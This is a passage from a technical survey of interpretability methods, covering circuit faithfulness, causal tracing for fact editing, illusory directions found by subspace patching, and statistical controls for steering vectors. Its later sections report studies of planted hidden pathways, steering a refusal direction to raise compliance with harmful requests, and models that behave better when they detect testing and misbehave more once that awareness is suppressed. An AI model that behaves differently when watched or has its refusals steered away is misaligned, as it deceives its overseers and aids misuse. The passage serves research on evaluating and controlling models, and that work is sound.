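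For the name-completion task, they started from a version of Wang and colleagues' circuit with 963 connections and made variants by replacing anywhere from one connection to 75% of them with others. Faithfulness misranked 6.1% of pairs of variants when they filled the excluded connections with activations from other prompts, 24.7% with average activations, and 19.5% with zeros. Random guessing would misrank about half, and faithfulness did no better than that on the later-year task with zeros, where it misranked 53.4%.

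The problem also affects circuits that search algorithms find. Across four algorithms and four tasks in pretrained models, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. The loss was usually small, with the wrongly preferred circuit giving the right answer 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average. Some disagreement between faithfulness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still choose the wrong answer when two are nearly tied. Among the edited circuits in pretrained models, the median loss from a misranking was 14 points when the replacements were zeros, compared with 1 point when they were activations from other prompts.

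Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement activations. The circuit's own heads receive these as input, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates them. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's original activations on some of the excluded connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. The replacements had come from real prompts in 50 of the 100 pairs, and 49 of those were corrected, so an activation that is normal in one prompt can evidently disrupt another.

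The search for a correction tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and counted a correction only if it also worked on new prompts. The 96 cases are weaker evidence for the explanation if the same search would often overturn a correct ranking. The behaviour score has the same problem, because it also replaces activations outside the circuit. It is consistent, since it uses the same replacements throughout, but it isn't neutral.

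### Does a located component show where to intervene?

If a circuit contains the parts of a model that matter for a task, it should help engineers decide which parts to keep or retrain. Seth and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They ranked the model's components by importance with several methods and removed the lowest-ranked 30%.

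| How the components were ranked | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Taylor, a standard pruning method | 102.7% |
| Best circuit method | 98.6% |
| Integrated-gradient attribution patching, a circuit method | 57.1% |
| Random | 51.9% |
| Worst circuit method | 50.2% |

The best circuit ranking clearly beat a random one but not the standard method, and the worst was no better than random. Across ten rankings, those with higher faithfulness under patching tended to preserve less accuracy (correlation −0.78). These results come from one model and one task, so the exact correlation may not hold elsewhere.

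Circuits gave no advantage in retraining on average. Seth and colleagues retrained 30% of the weights, chosen either by a circuit or at random, and froze the rest. The best circuit reached 69.7% accuracy against 66.7% for the random choice, a gap of nine questions out of 300. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and method, the difference was −0.1 percentage points. Both kinds of partial retraining damaged general language ability less than full retraining. A researcher who compared the circuit only with full retraining could therefore have credited the circuit with a benefit that came from freezing 70% of the weights. Each experiment used only one random seed, and Xu's results for Pythia 1B suggest that is too few.

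The same question applies to single layers in fact editing. Meng and colleagues used their noise-based patching, called causal tracing, to choose which MLP to edit when making a model assert a new, false claim. The edits worked, but without a control edit at another location, their success doesn't confirm that causal tracing found the right one.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, supplied it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at nine different layers. If p is the probability of the false answer, then

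edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds a large effect. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

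Part of the reason is that average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little to explain. Still, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and asking for the true answer. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. One plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh a fact stored at another without replacing it.

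Later studies have narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing favours components that read a fact out over those that look it up, and that edits to the read-out components are less robust. On this view, tracing finds components that affect the answer, but not the best ones to edit. The location that tracing finds can also depend on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings.

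*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined the same question in two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers with one another, whereas they asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. The study chose its editing sites by trying edits at different layers and token positions and measuring which worked.

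## Can patching a direction change behaviour that the direction does not normally control?

A feature such as the order of two names may take up only a small part of an activation. Researchers therefore also patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a vector of length 1, then

patched = corrupted + (v · clean − v · corrupted) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v. The patch replaces the corrupted activation's component along v with the clean one and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged.

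Researchers can't try every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they usually use an optimiser to find one. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It learns a rotation, and copying one of the rotated coordinates is the same as patching along one direction. A version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to patch. DAS trains on the behaviour itself, so its success on the training prompts is partly circular. Testing on new prompts can rule out overfitting, but the network may still not use a direction that works on them.

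### Two useless directions that work together

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a tracks the feature but has no effect on later layers. Coordinate b drives the output but is 0 on every prompt. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0).

Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes the corrupted activation's component along v from −1/√2 to the clean value, 1/√2. This adds √2 v = (1, 1) to the corrupted activation (−1, 0), giving (0, 1).

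| Patch | Patched activation | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| Along a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch converts a difference in a, which does not affect behaviour, into a change in b, which does. Patching along a direction at angle θ to the a-axis changes b by 2 sin θ cos θ. This change is largest at 45°, so an optimiser that maximises the effect will converge on an equal mixture of a and b.

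Checking the size of the patch would not reveal the problem. The patched activation has length 1, like the two natural ones, and the patch moves the activation by only 1.41, compared with 2 for the whole-activation patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers, which a matrix then maps to 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, although activations along them still vary with the prompt. Many of these dimensions are candidates for coordinate a.

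Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, looked for such directions in the name-completion task. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether to avoid the first or the second name, and that later heads use this signal to choose the answer. The layer-8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on new names and a new sentence template.

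Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should push the model towards the wrong name. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher average logit.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
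| Only the part that later layers read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, patching the direction removed almost half of the model's preference, yet patching the whole activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when the researchers removed the part that the output matrix maps to zero. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so for the second check they instead removed the part that does not affect the three main answer-writing heads. The residual-stream direction also closely matched the direction to which those heads are most sensitive, which the researchers had calculated without DAS. The cosine similarity was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions.

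To test whether the MLP's learned weights mattered, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. The effect was stronger than before. Whether such a direction exists therefore seems to depend on the MLP's position in the network rather than its learned weights.

They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a patch could change "Paris" to "Rome". They also showed that, across a range of layers, a common method of fact editing does nearly the same thing as changing the activation along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the edit almost completely stopped working. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little, since an edit can create a pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

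### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but deny that they are illusions. They argue that natural activations vary along ignored dimensions too, so a direction that correctly describes the network's representation may have a large ignored part.

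Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treated the third number as carrying the signal. If x is 1, patching along that number from a run with x = 5 changes the output to 5. Patching along only the part of this direction that affects the output raises it to just 1.8, a fifth of the original change, so the check would apparently reject the correct direction.

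That result depends on the length of the vector. The part that the output reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has length 0.45, but the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, so the correct direction passes the check, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, both before and after the split. The hidden layer in this network does transmit x, but the check does not identify which direction carries it. The check is more informative for the layer-8 MLP, where patching the whole activation did not move the output towards the wrong name.

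In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components carry the name-order signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The criticism of the fact experiment is harder to answer. The researchers used DAS to train each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have learned only to return that answer.

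The deeper disagreement is about which parts of a network count as real. In the toy network, rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and that an MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel out. Patching one direction would then expose a real signal that patching the whole activation hides. They think such pairs are unlikely, because they would have to exist in almost every MLP between two communicating components. Their experiment with random weights is the best evidence on this point, since training cannot have produced a cancelling pair there.

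Both sides agree that patching along the MLP direction changes the output, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the model. But this does not show that the MLP carries information about name order when the model runs normally, and the result of patching the whole activation is evidence against that claim.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched activation (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching commonly produces such activations. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

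To measure such departures, they compared patched activations with the natural ones the patches were supposed to imitate. One measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud of points into another. The baseline was the distance between sets of natural activations. Adding mean differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder and patching with DAS all produced distances above this baseline.

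An unusual activation is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. But if it activates part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, it can undermine a claim about the network's normal mechanism. In a small example from Grant and colleagues, adding the mean difference between two classes, as CAA does, moves both examples of class B into class A. For one of them, the whole effect comes from a neuron that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

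A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extension of the same example, the network normally gives a third answer when a context value exceeds 1. The patch lowers that threshold to 0.75, so a test that used only values below 0.75 would not detect the change.

### Can distance reveal the wrong mechanism?

The distance check in *reward-lens* uses the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the coordinates. By default, it flags values above 2. But in a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical point is about √768, or 28, from the mean by this measure. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag almost every natural activation with that many dimensions, so researchers need to set the threshold using unpatched activations.

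Even a well-chosen threshold may not identify the patches that matter. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to patches. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

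Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success that depended on a planted pathway above a genuine one, with 0.5 being chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of distance from nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

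Checking later layers worked better. This check clamped each later MLP neuron to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in a Qwen model. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%.

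Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. With only a few directions excluded, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in the Qwen model relied on such neurons.

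The low rate is only partly reassuring. As a positive control, Liu and Chen ran the same check on the planted pathways. It detected 80–94% of the successes that used out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside MLPs.

### Controls for a patch along one direction

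Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption that a patch does not activate a dormant circuit. Researchers rarely state this assumption. None of the ten interpretability papers Lin and Liu examined had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

The simplest control is to patch the whole activation at the same place. If this has no effect but patching one direction has a large effect, the direction may depend on a dormant pathway. A somewhat larger effect from the direction is not suspicious in itself, since the validated residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). Inside an MLP, researchers can also separately patch the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible,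 because a signal at that token position cannot bypass it.

Testing on held-out names, templates and facts also matters here. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names, it did much better on those sentences than on others. But their MLP direction passed a test with new names and a new template, so testing on held-out inputs cannot replace the whole-activation patch.

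Another control measures how large an effect the search for a direction can produce regardless of what the network represents. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding directions, replaces the two correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" and runs each method again. It then subtracts the effect on these words from the effect on the real answers.

Researchers can also choose directions without looking at the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that are as independent as possible. This method would avoid the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the two-coordinate example, because an activation's position along that direction exactly predicts its position along (1, −1)/√2.

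A check for unnatural activity should cover the later layers as well as the patched activation, and compare both with natural runs that give the same answer. Researchers should also test the check on a planted pathway to find out which kinds of unnatural activity it can detect.

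## Does a steering vector beat a random direction?

The donor run limits how far patching along a direction can move an activation. Steering has no such limit, because researchers add a fixed vector at whatever strength seems to work. To control for the size of the change, they commonly compare the steering vector with a random vector of the same length.

Steering vectors usually beat random directions by a wide margin. *Genesis Steering* (2026) built vectors from examples of refusal and compliance, then scored them by how often they made a model comply with harmful requests or, when reversed, refuse harmless ones. Vectors built from random samples of 128 examples of each kind scored about 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1 in two models. A random direction scored 0.18 in one and 0.08 in the other, even though the researchers tried it at every whole-number strength. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations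 within a plane instead of adding a vector. Random planes had little or no effect in five of its six models. The stronger controls described below also had average effects near zero in Raj's four models.

Results like these show that adding just any vector of the same length would not have had as large an effect, but they rule out little else because a random direction is a very weak baseline.

### Almost at right angles to everything

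The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To draw a direction with no preference for any part of the space (an isotropic direction), a researcher takes d independent normal random numbers and rescales the resulting vector z to length 1:

v = z / ‖z‖

Now choose any fixed direction u, and turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along u. The cosine between u and v is then simply the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

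1/√d

Activations in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, have 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between an isotropic random direction and a fixed vector should have a standard deviation of 0.014. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 320 such directions with a steering vector in this model and measured a standard deviation of 0.0141. Nine in ten of the cosines lay between −0.022 and +0.024.

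If a behaviour depends on only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, a random direction has about √(50/5,120), or a tenth, of its length in those 50, and the rest has no effect on the behaviour. A direction built from real activations will almost always do better than a random one, whatever concept those activations concerned.

Luo and colleagues also tested how closely a vector must align with the gradient of a behaviour score to beat random directions. They mixed a little of the gradient, which is the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest, into otherwise unrelated vectors. Vectors with a cosine of 0.07 to the gradient, which have 99.5% of their squared length in other directions, raised the score by 2.92 logits on average. The best of the 320 isotropic random directions raised it by 2.78.

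Isotropic directions still raised the score in this experiment, by 1.12 on average. Since v and −v are equally likely draws, any effect that reverses with the sign of the vector should average out to zero. The 1.12 must therefore come from something disturbances have in common whichever way they point. A steering result of +1 on this score would not show that the vector beats a random direction, although without the control it would look like a success.

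### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

A norm-matched control has the same length as the steering vector, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, partly because they can change the activation's length differently. Suppose both vectors are half as long as the activation they modify. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation and lengthens it by 12%. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the activation lengthens it by 24%, and one with a cosine of −0.3 shortens it by 3%.

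Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the effect of activation length separately from direction in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They turned activations to a fixed angle from a concept direction and then varied only their length. Length had little influence on the intended effect of steering. But under strong steering, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8.

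The larger problem is that later layers are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. A KL-matched control deals with this by equalising the change in the model's output. If p is the model's original probability distribution over next tokens and q is the distribution under steering, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

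The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. A shift from 50–50 between two words to 71–29 gives a divergence of 0.1. Luo and colleagues averaged the divergence over neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. For every vector, real or control, they searched for the coefficient that brought this average to between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not look at the behaviour score during the search, which keeps the search from favouring the steering vector.

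A standard approximation shows what this achieves. Let c be the coefficient, v the direction, s the behaviour score and ∇s its gradient. Let F be the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the output distribution changes as the activation moves in each direction. For small interventions, the average divergence κ and the change in score are

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Δs ≈ c (v · ∇s)

Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

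Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, the effect depends on how much a direction moves the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs the output overall, and a claim of specificity is about that ratio. Matching the lengths instead fixes c but lets vᵀFv vary. If vᵀFv were 4 for the steering vector and 0.01 for a random one, then at equal lengths the random vector would cause 1/400 of the divergence, and the researcher would in effect be comparing steering with no steering. The random vector would need to be 20 times as long to reach the same divergence.

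KL matching equalises the disturbance only on one set of prompts over a fixed number of tokens (16 in this study), so two vectors that match there may differ elsewhere. The approximation also becomes less accurate as interventions get larger. Luo and colleagues found that divergence rose with the square of the coefficient, but that the effect per unit of √κ was not constant, so a comparison made at one strength may not hold at another.

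### Controls that look more like real activations

Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. A control drawn from the main directions is harder to beat than an isotropic one, because later layers are likely to respond to them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these main directions. If the columns of a matrix U are the top eight and a is a list of eight normal random numbers, the control is

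v = Ua / ‖Ua‖

If the steering vector lay entirely within these eight dimensions, its cosine with such controls would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. Luo and colleagues measured 0.338, which implies that about 95% of the vector's length lies in those dimensions. Isotropic directions have about 4% of their length there.

The cut-off at eight is arbitrary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of whether models explain their own answers correctly, avoids a cut-off by drawing z from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations and then rescaling it to length 1. As a result, the control gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. The comparison tests whether any typical direction would have had the same effect.

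Label-shuffled directions test whether the recipe for making the vector would produce the effect without meaningful labels. If dᵢ is the difference between the positive and negative activations of pair i, swapping that pair's labels reverses the sign of dᵢ, so a shuffled direction is

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The texts, the layer and the averaging all stay the same. This makes label shuffling look like the strictest of these controls, and Luo and colleagues designated it as such before they ran their main experiment.

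Shuffling can still change more than the labels. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the shuffled training data contained many more distinct pairs of answer options than the real data. The researchers checked that this did not handicap the shuffled version, but reported it as an uncontrolled difference.

### One steering vector and 960 controls

Luo and colleagues built a CAA vector against sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how far it moved the logit difference between the two possible answers on 128 test items. They compared it with 320 isotropic directions, 320 from the eight-dimensional subspace and 320 label-shuffled ones, all KL-matched.

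The number of draws determined whether any result could pass their threshold of 0.01. They had first tried 100 per family, which gives a smallest possible p-value of 1/101. They corrected for the three families with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The smallest possible adjusted value was therefore 3/101, or 0.03, so no result could have passed. With 320 draws, the smallest possible adjusted value is 3/321, or 0.0093.

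The steering vector moved the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that reached 4.23 | Holm-adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Eight-dimensional subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
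| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The steering vector's effect is 80% above the 95th percentile for isotropic directions, but only 3% above the 95th percentile for shuffled directions. It missed the stricter significance threshold used for shuffled directions, although it would have passed at the more common level of 0.05.

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do well on its worst items. They took the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, and compared it with the same statistic for each control. The vector's value was −1.50, so on seven items steering moved the answer at least 1.5 logits the wrong way. The adjusted p-values were 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. With the correction undone, the first means that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well as the vector. This is limited evidence against the vector, because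 a direction with weak effects also does little harm on its worst items. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often this test would pass a good vector, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector lacks it.

The rules they had set in advance required the vector to pass both tests against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative.

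### Why shuffled vectors still resemble the original

The shuffled family was so hard to beat because many of its supposedly meaningless vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, as the last two columns of the table show. The four that reached 4.23 had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with the real vector. Within this family, the rank correlation between a control's cosine and its effect was 0.94.

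Suppose, as an extreme case, that every pair gives the same difference d. The shuffled vector is then d multiplied by the average of the random signs. With 128 pairs, that average is typically about +0.09 or −0.09, so the vector is short but points exactly along or against d. KL matching then scales it up to full strength, producing a copy of the steering vector or its opposite.

Real pairs agree only partly. Let u be the direction of the steering vector, with length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the part of each difference that lies along it. The shuffled vector's component along u is

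(1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ

The signs are independent, so this has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. By the same reasoning, the total length of the shuffled vector is close to rms(‖d‖)/√n. Dividing the first by the second cancels √n and gives the spread of the cosine:

A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A is the share of a typical pair difference that lies along the steering vector. If each difference consists of a shared part and an unrelated part of equal length, A is 1/√2, or 0.71. A doesn't depend on n, so adding more pairs doesn't lower it. For the vector in the experiment, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577.

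Luo and colleagues computed A for 21 combinations of dataset and layer in two related Qwen models and simulated 4,000 shuffles for each. The spread of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98. Computing A requires only the stored activations. The formula assumes that pair differences have similar lengths and will be less accurate when they do not.

The vectors that steer best probably have the most alignment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) divides the average length of the pair differences by the length of their mean. The ratio is 1 when all the differences are identical, and it grows as they cancel one another out. Datasets with ratios closer to 1 tended to yield vectors that steered more reliably. But agreement between pairs also raises A, so when the pairs agree more, the shuffled controls are more similar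 to the real vector.

### A valid test that may detect very little

None of this invalidates the p-value of 0.0156. A label-shuffling test is valid if the labels are exchangeable within pairs, whether or not the shuffled vectors resemble the original.

The resemblance makes real effects harder to detect. In the extreme case of identical pairs, about half of the shuffled vectors would be exact copies of the steering vector, and the p-value would be about 0.5 however strong the effect was. The test would still give false alarms at the stated rate, but it could never detect an effect. Passing with a high A is impressive because the steering vector had a stronger effect than vectors very similar to it, but failing may only mean that too many of the shuffled vectors were near-copies. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines next to the p-value. They thought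 of this analysis only after seeing the main result, and did not change their original verdict.

A separate reason to doubt the assumption about swapping labels is that every positive answer in the data used to build the vector began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". As with the answer letters in CAA, a vector that only promoted "No" could therefore pass. Ruling this out requires a control built from the competing concept.

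### Can any vector pass?

A negative result means little unless a vector that should pass the test would pass it. Luo and colleagues chose a positive control in advance, a vector for switching from English to French, and a harder comparison, a vector for making text less toxic. They tested both in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 items and 999 draws per family. They now used the 26th-smallest effect as the worst-item statistic.

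| Model | Vector | Mean effect | 26th-smallest effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic | 1.12 | −0.29 | fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic | 2.65 | 0.61 | pass |

So the full set of requirements is achievable. However, the positive controls faced a different kind of shuffling from the sycophancy vector. In every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight kept their labels and eight had them swapped. The signs then add up to zero, so whatever all the pairs share cancels out, and the shuffled vector becomes

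v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)

where d̄ is the mean difference, that is, the steering vector itself. This removes the main source of alignment and probably makes the controls easier to beat. It also weakens the justification for the p-value, which treats the original labelling as one more draw from the set of shuffles. No balanced shuffle leaves every label in place, so the original is not in that set. The passes show that a vector can beat balanced shuffles, but not that the sycophancy vector had a fair chance against the unbalanced ones. They were also fragile. None survived a sensitivity analysis that allowed the odds of the two labellings within a pair to depart from even by a factor of 1.10.

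The vectors with a known amount of gradient mixed in give a more direct measure of what the original comparison could detect. Luo and colleagues counted a level of mixing as detected if at least three of four such vectors exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families. This happened at a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient but not at 0.15. The CAA vector's own cosine was 0.154. A direction about as well aimed as the real one would therefore often have failed, and that makes its failure against the shuffled family weak evidence against it. (The rule here was simpler than the one behind the verdict, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.)

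*PRISM* (2026), which examines claims that models behave well only when they think someone is watching, uses a positive control to avoid a false conclusion. Before testing a new direction, the researchers intervened on a refusal direction, a kind already known to work. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 30.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 3.4 in Qwen3-32B. They drew no causal conclusion for Qwen, because if a steering method barely changes a known behaviour, a null result for a new direction doesn't show that the direction has no effect.

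### How much of the effect needs this exact direction?

Each family has a single p-value. Luo and colleagues also pooled all 960 controls and grouped them by their cosine with the steering vector, which shows how the effect grows as a direction gets closer to the steering vector.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Controls | Mean effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
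| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

The direction matters. Vectors pointing the opposite way lower the score, and the exact reverse of the steering vector lowered it by 3.90 at the same KL divergence.

But a control with a cosine of only 0.30 has about three-quarters of the effect. The curve is nearly flat above that, so many other directions would have worked almost as well, and the experiment can't identify the CAA vector as the model's own direction for resisting sycophancy. The curve is descriptive, because the controls at a cosine of 0.30 come from the subspace and shuffled families and differ from isotropic ones in more than their cosine. It also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

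### The same method on new questions

Luo and colleagues built new vectors from fact-checking claims and tested them on 1,024 fresh items. In Qwen3-14B, the vector raised the logit difference by 0.37 and its reverse lowered it by 0.90, but the share of correct answers did not reliably improve. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the vector passed on neither measure. In Gemma 3 27B, it moved the logit difference slightly the wrong way.

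Another test used 64 facts, each in two versions, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. A vector against sycophancy should help the model correct users who are wrong without making it contradict users who are right. Luo and colleagues scored the answers in two ways in both Qwen and DeepSeek. All four combinations improved when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on such a vector would normally report. In three of the four, the score fell when the user was right, as it would if the vector made the model contradict users in general. Beating a random direction, even a KL-matched one, would not have exposed this. In the remaining combination, the score improved, but accuracy with wrong users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

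The results differed again for free-text answers, which three human raters judged. By their ratings, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no sign of harm when the user was right. In Qwen, where the logit results had been better, the gain was under 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. The automatic judge's ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to replace them.

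### Random vectors in laboratories' safety tests

Developers also use steering to check their own safety evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers can suppress the internal signs of that recognition and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes doing this to an early version of the model with three contrastive vectors, for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting them made the model mention being tested less often and misbehave moderately more, mostly by cooperating with misuse.

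As a baseline, Anthropic steered with vectors described in the card as random. It built them from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one in which a train arrives at a station and one in which it leaves, rather than drawing them from an isotropic distribution. This is a stronger control than a random direction, because the difference between two real sentences lies among the directions the model uses. The control vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects on misbehaviour. Anthropic reports using "several" such vectors, and a handful can reveal a large general disturbance but is too few to provide a null distribution.

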